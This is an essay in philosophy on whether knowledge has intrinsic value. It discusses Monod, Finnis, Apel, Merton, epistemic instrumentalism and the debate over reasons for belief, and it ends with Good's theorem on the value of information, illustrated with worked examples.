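The French biochemist Jacques Monod, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1965, came closest to saying that a scientific way of knowing brings a whole value system with it. Monod (1970), in *Chance and Necessity*, argues that earlier societies drew both their knowledge and their values from stories about purpose in nature, an outlook he calls animism. Science began when people adopted the "postulate of objectivity". They stopped looking for purposes in nature and counted as knowledge only what comes from "the systematic confrontation of logic with experience", a phrase that a 1971 review in The New York Review of Books quotes from him. His argument from this postulate to an ethic goes roughly as follows:

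1. People can have objective knowledge only if they keep judgements of value separate from judgements of fact.
2. This rule is not itself a piece of objective knowledge, since by its own terms there was no such knowledge until people adopted it.
3. Adopting the rule is therefore an ethical choice.
4. The choice makes objective knowledge a value.
5. So whoever accepts the rule accepts an ethic in which knowledge is the supreme value and the measure of all the others.

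Step 2 is plausible, for much the same reason that we cannot use induction to justify induction. The problem is step 3, which assumes that if people don't know something objectively, they must have made an ethical choice to accept it. Athletics officials, for example, don't recognise a sprint record if the following wind was stronger than two metres per second. No measurement could have proved that rule correct, because it helps define what counts as a record. Somebody chose it for practical reasons, and the officials could change it if a different limit worked better. People might also adopt the postulate of objectivity for practical reasons, such as wanting to build bridges that stay up.

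The same example raises difficulties for step 4. A timekeeper who enforces the wind rule has a standard for sprint records, but he needn't care how fast anyone runs. Monod says the objectivity principle defines a value in order to establish the norm for knowledge. Accepting the principle does commit people to a standard for success in finding things out, just as playing chess commits them to treating checkmate as the aim. But they can accept it without thinking that finding things out is good.

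Monod reaches step 5 by shifting between two senses of "first". He begins by calling knowledge the "primary" and "axiomatic" value, meaning that we choose it before everything built on it. By the end of the chapter, he treats it as the supreme value. A charity may need a bank account before it can do anything else, but the account isn't its highest purpose. If knowledge were the measure of all other values, a painful experiment on an unwilling prisoner would be right whenever it taught us enough. Monod would surely resist this, since he says his ethic respects human beings as the creators and keepers of knowledge. But that reason protects people for the sake of knowledge, so it gives a prisoner little protection if we would learn more from his death than from his life. Most scientists would refuse the experiment anyway because, as Douglas pointed out, they treat knowledge as one good among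 several.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books raised two other objections. The first was that Monod never explains what counts as experience, or what it means to confront a theory with it, although philosophers had been working on both questions for centuries. The reviewer also asked why our values should form a single system at all. A Darwinian might expect a people's values to resemble a population, in which individual practices change more or less independently as circumstances change. A woman could then insist on objectivity in the laboratory and loyalty at home without having to judge either value by the other. When somebody put a similar question to Monod at a discussion in London, he answered that mankind cannot survive without a systematic code of values. That may be true, but it would recommend his ethic as useful to mankind without showing that every scientist has already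 accepted it.

Monod's complaint about modern life also counts against him. He says that societies have taken the wealth and power that science offers without accepting its ethic, so that science has won its place in people's practice "but not in their hearts". That means millions of people use science successfully without putting knowledge first. Monod considers them inconsistent, and he is partly right, because many traditional values rest on factual claims about gods, destiny or the direction of history, and some of those claims don't survive investigation. A villager who spares a grove only because she believes a spirit lives there loses that reason when she stops believing in the spirit. But she may go on sparing it for its shade, or because her mother loved it, without coming to value knowledge for its own sake.

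His ethic is also a poor basis for self-preservation. He says that a system of values is a true ethic only if it offers an ideal that could justify self-sacrifice, and he describes knowledge as something for people to serve rather than use. Nietzsche, too, linked the will to truth with a possible will to death. Anyone who argues from the value of knowledge to the value of staying alive has to explain why both writers thought that putting truth first might lead to a person's death.

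### Can anyone consistently deny that knowledge is good?

Another kind of argument is that people have no choice about valuing knowledge, because anyone who denies its value relies on it in doing so. The legal philosopher John Finnis published the best-known version in 1977. Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, sets it out step by step, along with the analysis of self-refutation that Finnis borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. A man who shouts that he is not shouting refutes himself, though he could truthfully whisper the same thing. But nobody can coherently assert "I am not thinking anything" in any manner, because asserting is a kind of thinking.

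Finnis puts the statement "truth is not worth pursuing" in this second group. Someone who seriously asserts a statement implies that he believes it and thinks it worth asserting because it is true. Finnis infers that the speaker also believes that truth is worth pursuing. So a person who seriously asserts that truth is not worth pursuing commits himself to contradictory beliefs.

Brandon accepts most of this argument but not the last inference. Asserting something commits a speaker to the view that the truth of at least one statement matters, but Finnis wants to conclude that it is better to believe any statement if it is true than if it is false. A man who tells a stranger that the bank closes at four implies that the closing time matters just then, but not that the number of pebbles on the beach matters. Brandon concedes that nobody can coherently deny that some truths matter, and remarks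 that in practice nobody ever has.

A person can also value truth as a means without valuing it as an end. Suppose Owen's granddaughter is about to leave a job she loves for a doctorate she doesn't want, and he tells her that knowledge is not worth having for its own sake. He thinks this is worth saying because it is true and a falsehood might lead her astray. But he cares only about her happiness, so he hasn't contradicted himself. His remark shows that he values one truth, at that moment, as a means to her happiness.

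A statement may be true even if nobody can coherently assert it. Brandon's example is that Descartes is certainly not thinking now, although Descartes could never have said so of himself. Similarly, knowledge might have no final value even if it were absurd for anyone to say so. Finnis uses self-refutation to answer sceptics and doesn't claim that it proves his case. He thinks the value of knowledge is obvious to anyone who has wondered about something and found out the answer. He regards knowledge as one basic good among several, doesn't think everybody must always be pursuing it, and doesn't derive the value of survival from it. According to Brandon, Finnis wanted to restore knowledge to its old place as a further part of the human good, in response to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had tried to explain law and morality by reference to human survival.

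The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel tried to derive an entire ethics from a similar argument. He held that claiming something is true means claiming that other people could examine it and agree, so nobody can do science entirely alone. Even a solitary thinker argues with imagined critics. He concluded that anyone who argues seriously already recognises other people as equal partners in the discussion, whom they must not deceive or silence, and that anyone who argues against these norms relies on them in doing so. From this he derived a duty to secure the survival of humanity, the community in which real arguments take place, and a duty to bring that community closer to an ideal one in which everyone can take part.

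If Apel's argument worked, it would bring us much closer to the value of survival than Finnis does, though Apel is concerned with the survival of the species, for which a person might have to give her own life. Jürgen Habermas, who shared much of Apel's approach, pointed out that people may be unable to avoid certain rules while they argue, but it doesn't follow that those rules bind them when they are doing something else. Suppose a prison governor reasons scrupulously with a doctor about the cause of an outbreak and then goes on underfeeding the prisoners. Lying to the doctor would undermine the inquiry, but underfeeding the prisoners doesn't contradict anything he said to the doctor. Apel could reply that the prisoners may know something about the outbreak, so the governor is a worse inquirer if he refuses to hear them. That gives the governor a good reason to question the prisoners, but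 not a reason to feed them properly.

The American writer Sam Harris asks what evidence could persuade someone who doesn't value evidence that he should, and what argument could persuade someone who doesn't value logic. He concludes that science depends on values just as morality does, so this dependence doesn't put moral claims at a disadvantage. Harris is right about the limits of persuasion, as Popper was, but "value evidence" can mean either being disposed to change one's mind when evidence comes in or thinking that evidence is a good thing to have. A person needs only the disposition to be persuaded, just as a gambler can dread his bank statement and still believe what he reads there.

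Admiring evidence would be no use without the disposition to follow it. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles offers him. Whenever Achilles appeals to a rule of inference, the tortoise grants it and tells him to write it down as another premise, but never draws the conclusion. Similarly, someone could add "evidence is valuable" to his beliefs and still ignore evidence.

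Almost everyone is disposed to consult evidence about some things. A father who dismisses every study of vaccines still looks for traffic before he crosses the road. He is unwilling to consult evidence about vaccines in the same way, but fear for his child might change that, even if he never came to value knowledge for its own sake.

### What a research community needs

Science is also collective, and a group may need values that its individual members could do without. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science as an institution. Under *universalism*, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, race or religion of the person who makes it. *Communism*, in Merton's sense, makes findings common property, so scientists publish them instead of keeping them secret. *Disinterestedness* requires scientists not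 to let personal advantage shape their results. *Organised scepticism* requires them to withhold judgement until they have the evidence, even about things others consider sacred.

Merton thought that these norms help science extend reliable knowledge and that scientists also believe the norms are morally right. He attributed the rarity of fraud largely to rivals checking one another's work, and he didn't suppose that scientists are unusually noble.

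The mathematician Jacob Bronowski went further in *Science and Human Values* (1956). He argued that people who want to discover the truth by testing have to observe and think independently, which leads to originality and then to dissent. A community that depends on dissent has to protect dissenters, so it needs tolerance based on respect rather than indifference. Bronowski extended the argument to freedom, justice and human dignity. He thought these values arose from the practice of science rather than from outside it, because no community could do science for long without developing them.

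Soviet biology partly supports him. In 1948 the authorities suppressed genetics in favour of the doctrines of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected it, and the country's biologists fell years behind. But physicists did excellent work under the same regime. Lev Landau spent a year in prison from 1938 to 1939, and in 1941 he published a theory of superfluid helium that contributed to his Nobel Prize. Apparently the tolerance that science needs can be quite narrow, and a government that lets physicists disagree about physics may get good work from them even while it imprisons people for other kinds of dissent.

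Competent researchers can also serve cruel ends, or opposite ones. Labaree (2019), in *Max Weber’s “Science as a Vocation”*, notes that German scientific skill helped drive the war during which Weber gave his lecture. Fritz Haber, who had found how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, directed the German chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915. The French chemist Victor Grignard worked on poison gas for the other side. Both men won Nobel Prizes for chemistry. In *Science and Humanism*, his introduction to a volume about the hope that science will improve human life, Chakravartty also grants that nothing intrinsic to the sciences makes them a cause of moral progress.

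Bronowski might reply that this secret work depended on an open community, since both chemists had learned their trade from other people's freely published research. This is true, and a world of closed laboratories would probably learn less over a century than a world of open ones. But openness is then valuable as a means to knowledge, and valuing it in this way does not rule out making poison gas. If anything, Merton's norm of common property would have required Haber to publish his methods.

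An individual user of science needs far less than a research community does. To use a forecast well, Ruth has to accept it even when it is unwelcome, but she doesn't have to publish anything, protect dissenters or give strangers an equal hearing. Weber said that getting students used to "inconvenient" facts is close to a moral achievement, but a general planning an unjust invasion also needs to accept unwelcome reports about the roads. Weber asked similarly little of religious believers. A devout Catholic attending his lectures on church history had only to grant that anyone who explains an event without miracles has to explain it as historians do.

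Still, Ruth's forecasts depend on thousands of people who record the weather honestly and share what they find. She has reason to want those people to follow Merton's norms, just as a diner has reason to want a restaurant's kitchen to be clean even if he doesn't clean his own. Perhaps it would be unfair of her to enjoy the forecasts and refuse to do her share, but that judgment depends on a premise about fairness that meteorology doesn't provide.

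Even the research community may not need members who value knowledge for its own sake. Suppose a company laboratory employs chemists who work for wages and reviewers who earn a bonus for each error they catch, and its owners want only a vaccine that sells. If the company designed the bonuses well, the laboratory could practise organised scepticism and get reliable results. But its staff would have no reason to ask how galaxies formed, because nobody would buy the answer. People with Weber's sense of vocation take up such questions. They may also be more careful where checking is difficult, since someone who would be ashamed of a wrong result needs less supervision than someone who worries only about losing a bonus. A research community therefore has good reason to recruit such people, but many of its other members can be motivated by money.

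## Is there reason to follow the evidence if one does not care about truth?

The chemists in the company laboratory have a reason to believe what their instruments show, because a wrong result would cost them a bonus. It is less obvious what reason a person has when nothing depends on the result and she isn't curious about it. If epistemic instrumentalists are right that epistemic norms have authority only through our goals, someone with no relevant goal might be free to ignore the evidence. In *Epistemic normativity*, Hilary Kornblith (1993) argued that epistemic norms are hypothetical imperatives that still apply to everyone, because they depend only on a person's wanting something or other.

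### Wanting anything at all

Kornblith began by rejecting two simpler accounts, which McGrath sets out in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*. The first appeals to the meanings of words, but even if "justified" means "good in some way", a sceptic can reply that no beliefs are justified. The second comes from W. V. Quine, who described epistemology as a branch of engineering, the technology of seeking truth. This doesn't explain why truth is a better target than falsehood, since we could also define a technology of seeking falsehood.

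Kornblith's own argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has desires.
2. People try to satisfy their desires by weighing the costs and benefits of what they might do, and they use beliefs to do this.
3. The weighing generally serves them well only if those beliefs are true, along with the many other beliefs that feed into them.
4. So everyone has a practical reason to want ways of forming beliefs that tend to produce truths, "whether he otherwise cares about truth or not".
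5. So everyone has a practical reason to want beliefs that satisfy epistemic norms, since these norms favour such ways of forming beliefs.

Suppose Owen cares only about making marmalade. He still needs true beliefs about when bitter oranges reach the shops, how hot the sugar has to get, and whether his thermometer works. He doesn't have to value truth for its own sake, or even to have thought about it.

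Kornblith was partly answering Stephen Stich, another American philosopher, who asked in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) why anyone should care whether their beliefs are true. Stich pointed out that a belief counts as true only relative to some way of matching thoughts to things, and that our intuitions favour one of many such ways. If the name "Jonah" refers to the man people first used it for, the belief that Jonah existed may be true even if somebody made up the story of the fish. If it refers to whoever fits the story, the same belief is probably false. Stich saw no reason to assume that the beliefs our intuitions count as true will always serve us best. He proposed judging ways of thinking by how well they lead to what we value for its own sake.

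Kornblith replied with an example. Suppose we value only happiness for its own sake and have to choose between two toasters. With a mind that aims at truth, we will find out which toaster would make us happier. Kornblith thought that with a mind that aims at happiness, we would believe only what it made us happiest to believe about the toasters, so we would do better with a mind that aims at truth.

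The philosopher Selim Berker calls this argument "baffling" in a class handout, *The Value of True Belief* (2011). Some invented numbers show why. Suppose toaster A would bring its buyer 10 units of happiness and toaster B only 6, but the buyer's brother designed B, so believing B is better would be comforting. If the comfort adds 2 units, believing in B and buying it would bring only 8, so the happiness-seeking mind believes the truth and buys A. If the comfort adds 5, believing in B and buying it would bring 11, so the happiness-seeking mind does that instead. The happiness-seeking mind therefore either agrees with the truth-seeking mind or makes the buyer happier.

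McGrath makes a similar point. A mind that served our interests perfectly would have true beliefs about oncoming cars and steep drops, but might have comforting false ones about its owner's popularity, or about politics and religion. Kornblith's best defence is probably that nobody can have such a mind, because people who get used to believing what they like will eventually do so about dangers too. McGrath treats this as an empirical question. Berker mentions evidence that most people think they are better drivers, healthier, and less obnoxious on the phone than average, and that these beliefs may well be useful. If so, people already combine accurate beliefs with flattering ones to some extent. Kornblith has therefore shown that everyone has some reason to want habits that produce true beliefs, but we may have more reason to want habits that allow exceptions.

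### Unicycles in Mexico City

Thomas Kelly made a more influential objection in 2003, which Berker summarises in another handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011). Kelly had no interest in knowing whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, or whether Hubert Humphrey, an American vice-president, was an only child. Yet strong evidence on either question would give him a reason to believe what it supported. Kelly also considered a film whose ending he would rather not know before seeing it. If a friend told him the ending, he would have a good reason to believe her, although believing her would frustrate his only goal in the matter.

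One response is that anyone who has beliefs has the goal of truth, because beliefs by their nature aim at truth. Kelly thinks this confuses the aim of a thing with the aim of the person who has it. The function of a heart is to pump blood, but a person can have a heart without having any goals about blood.

Worsnip points out in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals* that he has no significant reason to find out how many unicycles there are in Mexico City. But if somebody shows him strong evidence that there are 5,327, he has a strong reason to believe it. The evidence seems to count in favour of the belief even though he has no goal of knowing the number. Crediting him with a general goal of believing truths would not explain the difference, because that goal would also give him a reason to go and count.

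If reasons for belief depend on goals, people have no reasons where they have no goals, and so have fewer reasons than they seem to have. Philosophers call this the "too few reasons" objection, a label that *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby, 2022) traces to a 2007 book by Mark Schroeder.

A further difficulty arises if practical goals count as well as the goal of truth. Worsnip imagines having good evidence that he may soon lose his job. Believing this would help him look for another job, but it would also set off an anxiety disorder. If all reasons for belief come from a person's goals, he has two reasons of the same kind, one for the belief and one against it. Yet there seems to be a sense of "ought" in which the evidence settles what he ought to believe and his anxiety is irrelevant.

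### Standing goals and general policies

Instrumentalists have several replies, but which ones they can use depends on what they claim. Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* distinguishes instrumentalism about the content of epistemic norms from instrumentalism about their force. On the content version, rational belief just is belief that serves one's goal of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. On the force version, the norms may require anything, including following the evidence whatever one wants, but we have reason to obey them only to the extent that doing so serves our goals.

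In his example, Nancy has no desire to know the official drink of Delaware. A friend she knows to be extremely reliable tells her that it is milk. The content version implies that no norm directs her to believe him, since she doesn't have the goal of being right about the drink. A defender of the force version can say that belief is the rational response, but must still find some goal of Nancy's that gives her a reason to be rational. Kornblith's argument concerns force, so even if it succeeded, it would not help a philosopher who defines rational belief by the believer's own epistemic goals.

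Schroeder suggests that Nancy does have a relevant goal, because any truth might turn out to be useful. For example, she could one day win a million dollars by answering a quiz question about Delaware. Willoughby generalises this idea by comparing accurate belief to health. A woman may never think about her health, but she needs it to dance, work or raise children, so she has reason to look after it even as her other goals change. He calls health an *embedded goal*. Similarly, a child who wants to win at chess has castling early as an embedded goal, even if he has never heard of castling, the move that protects the king. Conforming to epistemic norms helps people to earn trust, hold conversations and stay in practice for occasions when accuracy matters, so most people have steady reasons to conform, whatever they want that day.

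This explains much of the force that evidence has for us, but not every case. Even if Nancy had only an hour to live and no quizzes ahead of her, her friend's word would still seem a strong reason to believe that the drink is milk. Embedded goals also compete with other goals. For example, a guest on a diet may reasonably eat cake at her mother's birthday party. But if a colleague reveals that a television character has died, a viewer's wish to be surprised that evening doesn't seem to weigh against the colleague's testimony at all. Willoughby accepts that embedded goals do not give epistemic norms force in every possible case, and he thinks other instrumentalists were wrong to promise that they could.

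Other instrumentalists defend general policies rather than individual beliefs. A policy of following the evidence serves nearly everyone over a lifetime, so perhaps it gives us a reason to follow the evidence on every occasion, even when doing so is useless. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, object that this is like following a map where one has good grounds for thinking it wrong, because it is usually right. Philosophers have long made the same objection to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that generally have the best results.

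McGrath gives a more exact diagnosis. When he moves his car from the driveway to the quiet street outside, he has a reason to wear a seat belt, because wearing one whenever the car is moving is a good policy. But the reason is so weak that slight discomfort could outweigh it. On the motorway from Philadelphia to New York he has a strong reason, which comes from the danger of that road rather than the value of the habit. He then imagines believing that his cat is outdoors until his wife remarks how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf. Her remark is a powerful reason to change his mind. If asked for his reason, he would mention what she said, and it would be peculiar to talk about the benefits of truthful habits.

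McGrath concludes that Kornblith has shown why people should care about being the sort of person who generally follows the evidence, but not that this is why a particular piece of evidence gives someone a reason for a particular belief. This seems right, and it explains why Kornblith's argument can look convincing when we consider a whole life but hopeless when we consider the unicycle example.

### Norms that bind without giving reasons

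Hannon and Woodard answer the objection by giving up the claim that everyone always has a reason to follow the evidence. They think epistemic norms exist because people have to rely on one another's word. If two neighbours draw conclusions by the same rules, each can trust what the other says without rechecking all the evidence. Communities therefore teach these rules to children, distrust people who break them, and criticise wishful thinking even when it benefits the thinker. People come to feel that the rules bind them regardless of their goals, and this feeling probably makes the rules work better.

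In one of Hannon and Woodard's examples, Alexei has very good evidence that his wife is having an affair. If he believed it, he would turn cold towards her and the marriage would end, so he convinces himself that she is faithful. Hannon and Woodard say that he is not believing as he ought, because the norm applies to him whatever he wants. Etiquette applied to Foot's indifferent guest in the same way, even though the guest might have had no reason to obey it. Hannon and Woodard accept the surprising consequence that a person can have no reason to believe something they ought to believe, though they expect such people to be extremely rare.

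Worsnip doubts that an "ought" like this matters much. We could define what a person "counter-epistemically ought" to believe as whatever would serve someone whose only goal was to believe falsehoods, but nobody would care about violating that "ought". If the epistemic "ought" has no more bearing on what to believe, it is hard to see why we should care about violating it either.

Hannon and Woodard can answer that communities need reliable witnesses. This explains why Alexei's neighbours care about his standards, and why he usually should too, since they will trust him less if he ignores evidence. The answer is less helpful for a castaway who decides, on no evidence, that the number of stars is even. Nobody will ever rely on his word, yet something still seems wrong with his belief.

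### Instrumental reasons need explaining too

Instrumentalism remains attractive despite these difficulties because it seems to explain epistemic norms without appealing to anything mysterious. Scientists can study what people want and which methods help them get it. Berker objects that instrumental normativity does not come "for free". The advice to Owen about his thermometer and the advice to Ruth about the weather model both rely on the principle that people ought to take the means to their ends. Instrumentalists still have to explain why that principle binds anyone.

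It is also doubtful that every desire creates reasons. McGrath cites Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. If turning them on gives him no pleasure and serves no further purpose, he may have no reason to do it. McGrath suggests that Kornblith could appeal instead to aims that people have reason to have. But Kornblith would then have to explain those reasons, and they might be as independent of desire as the ones he was trying to avoid.

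Worsnip's opponents explain the principle "when your evidence supports a claim, you have a strong reason to believe it" by appealing to another, "when believing a claim would further your goals, you have a strong reason to believe it". Worsnip notes that the two principles have the same form, and it isn't clear why a naturalist should find the one about goals easier to accept. Instrumentalists recommend following the evidence, so they also need facts about what it supports, and they don't derive those facts from anyone's goals.

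Worsnip himself thinks that evidence makes a belief fitting, much as danger makes fear fitting. Suppose a tiger is about to pounce, and tigers attack more readily when they smell fear. Fear would then be bad for the person facing the tiger, but the tiger's teeth would still be an excellent reason to be afraid. An instrumentalist could reply that "reason" here means only that the fear matches the danger, which leaves open whether the person has any authoritative reason to feel it. This is consistent, but she would have to say the same about regret, admiration, hope and grief, and deny that a terrible loss is by itself a genuine reason to grieve.

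### What people outside philosophy think

Both sides rely on claims about how people ordinarily judge beliefs. Willoughby concedes that philosophers judge as though epistemic norms had force everywhere, but says that experiments should test how uniform this judgement is. The psychologists Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo studied a closely related question in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021). In three studies, people judged what others should believe when the evidence conflicted with a moral obligation. For instance, someone might have evidence that a friend committed a crime but feel that loyalty required believing him innocent.

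Participants often treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence did not support. They required less evidence for a morally beneficial belief than for a morally risky one. This resembles Rudner's account of scientists and what Douglas called the indirect role of values. But participants sometimes also treated a belief's moral value as itself a justification, and recommended the belief to others despite poor evidence. Values then play a direct role, which Douglas rules out when scientists judge evidence.

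The findings make it hard to claim that common sense treats only evidence as relevant to what people should believe. They support instrumentalism less than they might seem to, because participants were weighing moral obligations, not the believer's convenience. A participant who said a woman should believe in her friend's innocence could also have agreed that the evidence was a reason to think him guilty, but that loyalty outweighed it.

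In another article the same year, Cusimano and Lombrozo suggested that teaching people how scientific reasoning works may not be enough to make them use it, and that they may also need to be persuaded that it is worth using. A woman could pass a statistics exam and still think it disloyal to apply what she had learned to her brother's trial.

### Companions in guilt

The dispute also matters for ethics. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that we should not believe in moral reasons that bind people whatever they want, because such reasons would be unlike anything else in the universe. Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) replies with a "companions in guilt" argument, which defends something by showing that the objection to it applies equally to something we accept. Cuneo argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what we have reason to believe.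 He holds that there are epistemic facts and concludes that there are moral facts too.

Moral reasons look suspicious because they seem to bind us regardless of our desires, and because it is hard to find a place for them among the things that physicists and biologists study. If reasons for belief have the same features, we can't reject moral reasons on these grounds without rejecting reasons for belief too. Rejecting both is awkward, because a philosopher who says there are no reasons for belief can't also say that we have reason to believe him.

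Berker's summary of Kelly notes that opponents of categorical moral reasons often adopt instrumentalism about belief. They can then say that reasons for belief pose no problem for their view because those reasons depend on our goals. This is why Kelly's trivial truths matter so much. If Worsnip has a reason to believe that there are 5,327 unicycles in Mexico City, and no goal of his explains it, this reply fails, and the objection that categorical reasons are too strange to exist loses most of its force.

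A sceptic can still deny that there are categorical reasons of either kind. Jonas Olson, who defends a view like Mackie's, argues that this denial is not self-defeating. He can say that his view is true and that the evidence supports it without claiming that everyone has a categorical reason to believe it. Similarly, a referee can say that a move breaks the rules of chess without implying that anybody has a reason to play. But Olson must then treat Worsnip's reason to believe in the unicycles as an illusion.

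Even if Cuneo's reply to Mackie works, someone might accept categorical reasons for belief and reject moral ones on other grounds. Evidence makes a claim more probable, which partly explains why everyone should take it into account. It is much less clear why a selfish man has reason to be kind. To defend moral reasons fully, a philosopher would still have to explain where they come from.

### Reasons to believe and the value of knowing

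Even if evidence gives people categorical reasons for belief, as Kelly and Worsnip argue, it may not follow that true belief or knowledge has final value, or that everybody who responds to evidence recognises such value. Worsnip himself denies that these reasons show true beliefs to be valuable in themselves. A tiger is a reason for fear, but this doesn't make the fear of tigers worth having, and nobody has a reason to look for tigers in order to be properly afraid of them. Likewise, Worsnip has a reason to believe the figure for unicycles when he sees the evidence, but no comparable reason to look for that evidence.

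Deriving the reasons from the value of true belief also gives the wrong results. McGrath considers his true belief that a ball of dust on his floor last Tuesday was two inches long. He cannot see that this belief makes the world any better. If the belief has some value, it must be tiny, whereas the evidence for the belief could be very strong. Stephen Grimm uses a similar example to pose a dilemma. If only truths that matter to us have final value, that value cannot explain why we may criticise someone for carelessly concluding that there are eighteen specks of dust on his desk. If all truths have final value, knowing the number of specks is worth something for its own sake, which Grimm finds deeply implausible.

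Someone who values having true beliefs could also accept one false belief in exchange for many true ones, but the exchange would not be evidence for the false one. In Worsnip's example, an angel offers to reveal the truth about everything else to anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 5. If reasons for belief came from the value of having true beliefs, the offer would be an excellent epistemic reason to believe it. But the belief would still be irrational. At most, the offer would give a person a good reason to get himself to hold it.

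Truth can still be the standard for assessing beliefs, much as making money, in Berker's comparison, is the standard for judging whether a decision is financially wise. Knowledge may have final value for some other reason, as Finnis thought, but the authority of evidence doesn't establish that it does, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to produce more knowledge or to live longer to have it. A dying woman who hears the clock strike four has a strong reason to believe that it is four o'clock, but this doesn't give her a reason to want to be alive at five, when the clock will give her new evidence.

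## When is more knowledge useful whatever one's goals are?

The dying woman has no reason to wait for another chime, but people about to make a decision usually have some reason to look for evidence first. A theorem in decision theory makes this idea precise. The theorem holds whatever the person wants, and it is probably the best support for the claim that knowledge is useful regardless of one's goals.

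The theorem answers a puzzle that the British philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 when criticising the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. Suppose we are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. His probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him differs from his probability given everything we know about the race. On the view Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct, so it is unclear why we should bet on the basis of the second. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes how the statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 by proving that people who use more evidence can expect to do at least as well by their own standards. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

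### Good's theorem

Good considers an agent who maximises expected utility. She gives each possible outcome a number for how much she wants it, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the act with the highest total. She also updates by Bayes' rule, or *conditionalises*. When she learns something, her new probability for any claim is the one she previously gave it on the supposition that she would learn that thing. As she judges beforehand, free information never lowers the expected utility of her decision, and raises it only if some possible result would change her choice.

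Suppose Ruth can either sell her standing grass today, which is worth 5 to her, or make hay. Hay is worth 10 if the week is dry and nothing if it rains, and she thinks a dry week is 40% likely. Without further information, making hay has an expected value of 4, so she sells and gets 5. If she could find out the weather for certain before choosing, she would make hay in a dry week and sell in a wet one, for an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

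A real forecast is less reliable. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, whether the week turns out dry or wet.

| Forecast | Chance of this forecast | Chance of a dry week given the forecast | Value of making hay | Value of selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 44% | 73% | 7.3 | 5 |
| Wet | 56% | 14% | 1.4 | 5 |

If Ruth ignores the forecast, she has to choose one of the last two columns and accept its average, which is 4 for making hay and 5 for selling. If she reads the forecast, she can take the higher figure in each row, so she can expect 0.44 × 7.3 + 0.56 × 5, or about 6.

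The general proof works the same way:

1. List every possible result of the observation, and the expected utility of each act given each result.
2. An agent who doesn't look has to perform the same act whatever the result would have been. Her expected utility is that act's average over the results, weighted by how probable they are.
3. An agent who looks can perform the best act for each result. For every result, this act is at least as good as the one she would have performed without looking.
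4. So her average is at least as high. It is strictly higher if, for at least one result that might occur, the act she would otherwise have chosen is no longer among the best.

Schwarz gives a shorter version of steps 2 to 4 in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Choosing before learning gives the maximum of some averages, choosing afterwards gives the average of some maxima, and the first can never exceed the second.

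If the price of hay falls so that it is worth only 4 even in a dry week, selling is better whatever the weather, and even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to Ruth. Weak evidence can be worthless too. At the old price, if a forecast that was right 55% of the time predicted a dry week, the value of making hay would rise to only about 4.5, so she would still sell.

Good did not claim that information always leads to a better result. The 80% forecast has a 12% chance of wrongly predicting a dry week, in which case Ruth loses the 5 she could have had, and a 32% chance of rightly predicting one, in which case she gains an extra 5. Before she reads the forecast, her expected gain from using it exceeds her expected loss by 1.

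### Which knowledge is worth having

By Good's reasoning, the forecast is worth nothing to Owen because it wouldn't change anything he does. Kornblith relied on a similar idea when he argued that anyone who wants anything has a use for true beliefs, but Good's theorem is more specific about which ones. A belief has to be able to change a choice the person might make.

People with more decisions to make generally have more use for information. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) proves a general result about adding a separate decision whose payoffs are added to those of the first. If the forecast is worth 1 to Ruth for her hay and another 0.5 for deciding when to shear her sheep, it is worth 1.5 to her in total. Its value for shearing can't be negative, because Good's theorem applies to that decision too.

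It doesn't follow that Ruth should prefer whichever report contains more information. *When Does Less Information Pay* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026, preprint) compares all the ways of grouping four equally likely states of the world. One of its examples can be put in terms of weather. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, east and west winds are equally likely, and wind and rain are independent. One report always indicates whether it will rain, which is one bit of information. Another always gives the wind direction but indicates whether it will rain only when the wind is from the west. The second report contains 1.5 bits on average, yet a farmer who relies on it will be right about rain only 75% of the time, because she has to guess whenever the wind is from the east. A sailor who cares more about wind than rain might well prefer the second report.

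If the first report also gave the wind direction, Ruth would lose nothing, since she could ignore the addition. More information is never worse for her when it includes everything she had before. When each of two reports contains something the other lacks, we can't say which is more useful until we know what someone wants to do with them.

### When free information does harm

The simplest exception to the rule that more information is better is information that takes time or money to get. Good excluded this case by assuming that the information is free. Neth notes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody thinks you have to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or think for long before braking at a red light. If the price of a forecast is subtracted from Ruth's payoff, she should pay at most 1 for the 80% forecast and at most 2 for a perfect one.

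Sometimes a belief affects the outcome directly. Schwarz adapts an example from the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, in which a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography prefers the novel because she likes suspense. Even if reading a plot summary took no money or effort, it would spoil the novel, and she would then choose the biography and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel. Her enjoyment of the novel depends on whether she knows who the villain is, not on who it is. The example violates an assumption of Good's proof, that an act has the same value in a given state of the world whether or not the agent has made the observation.

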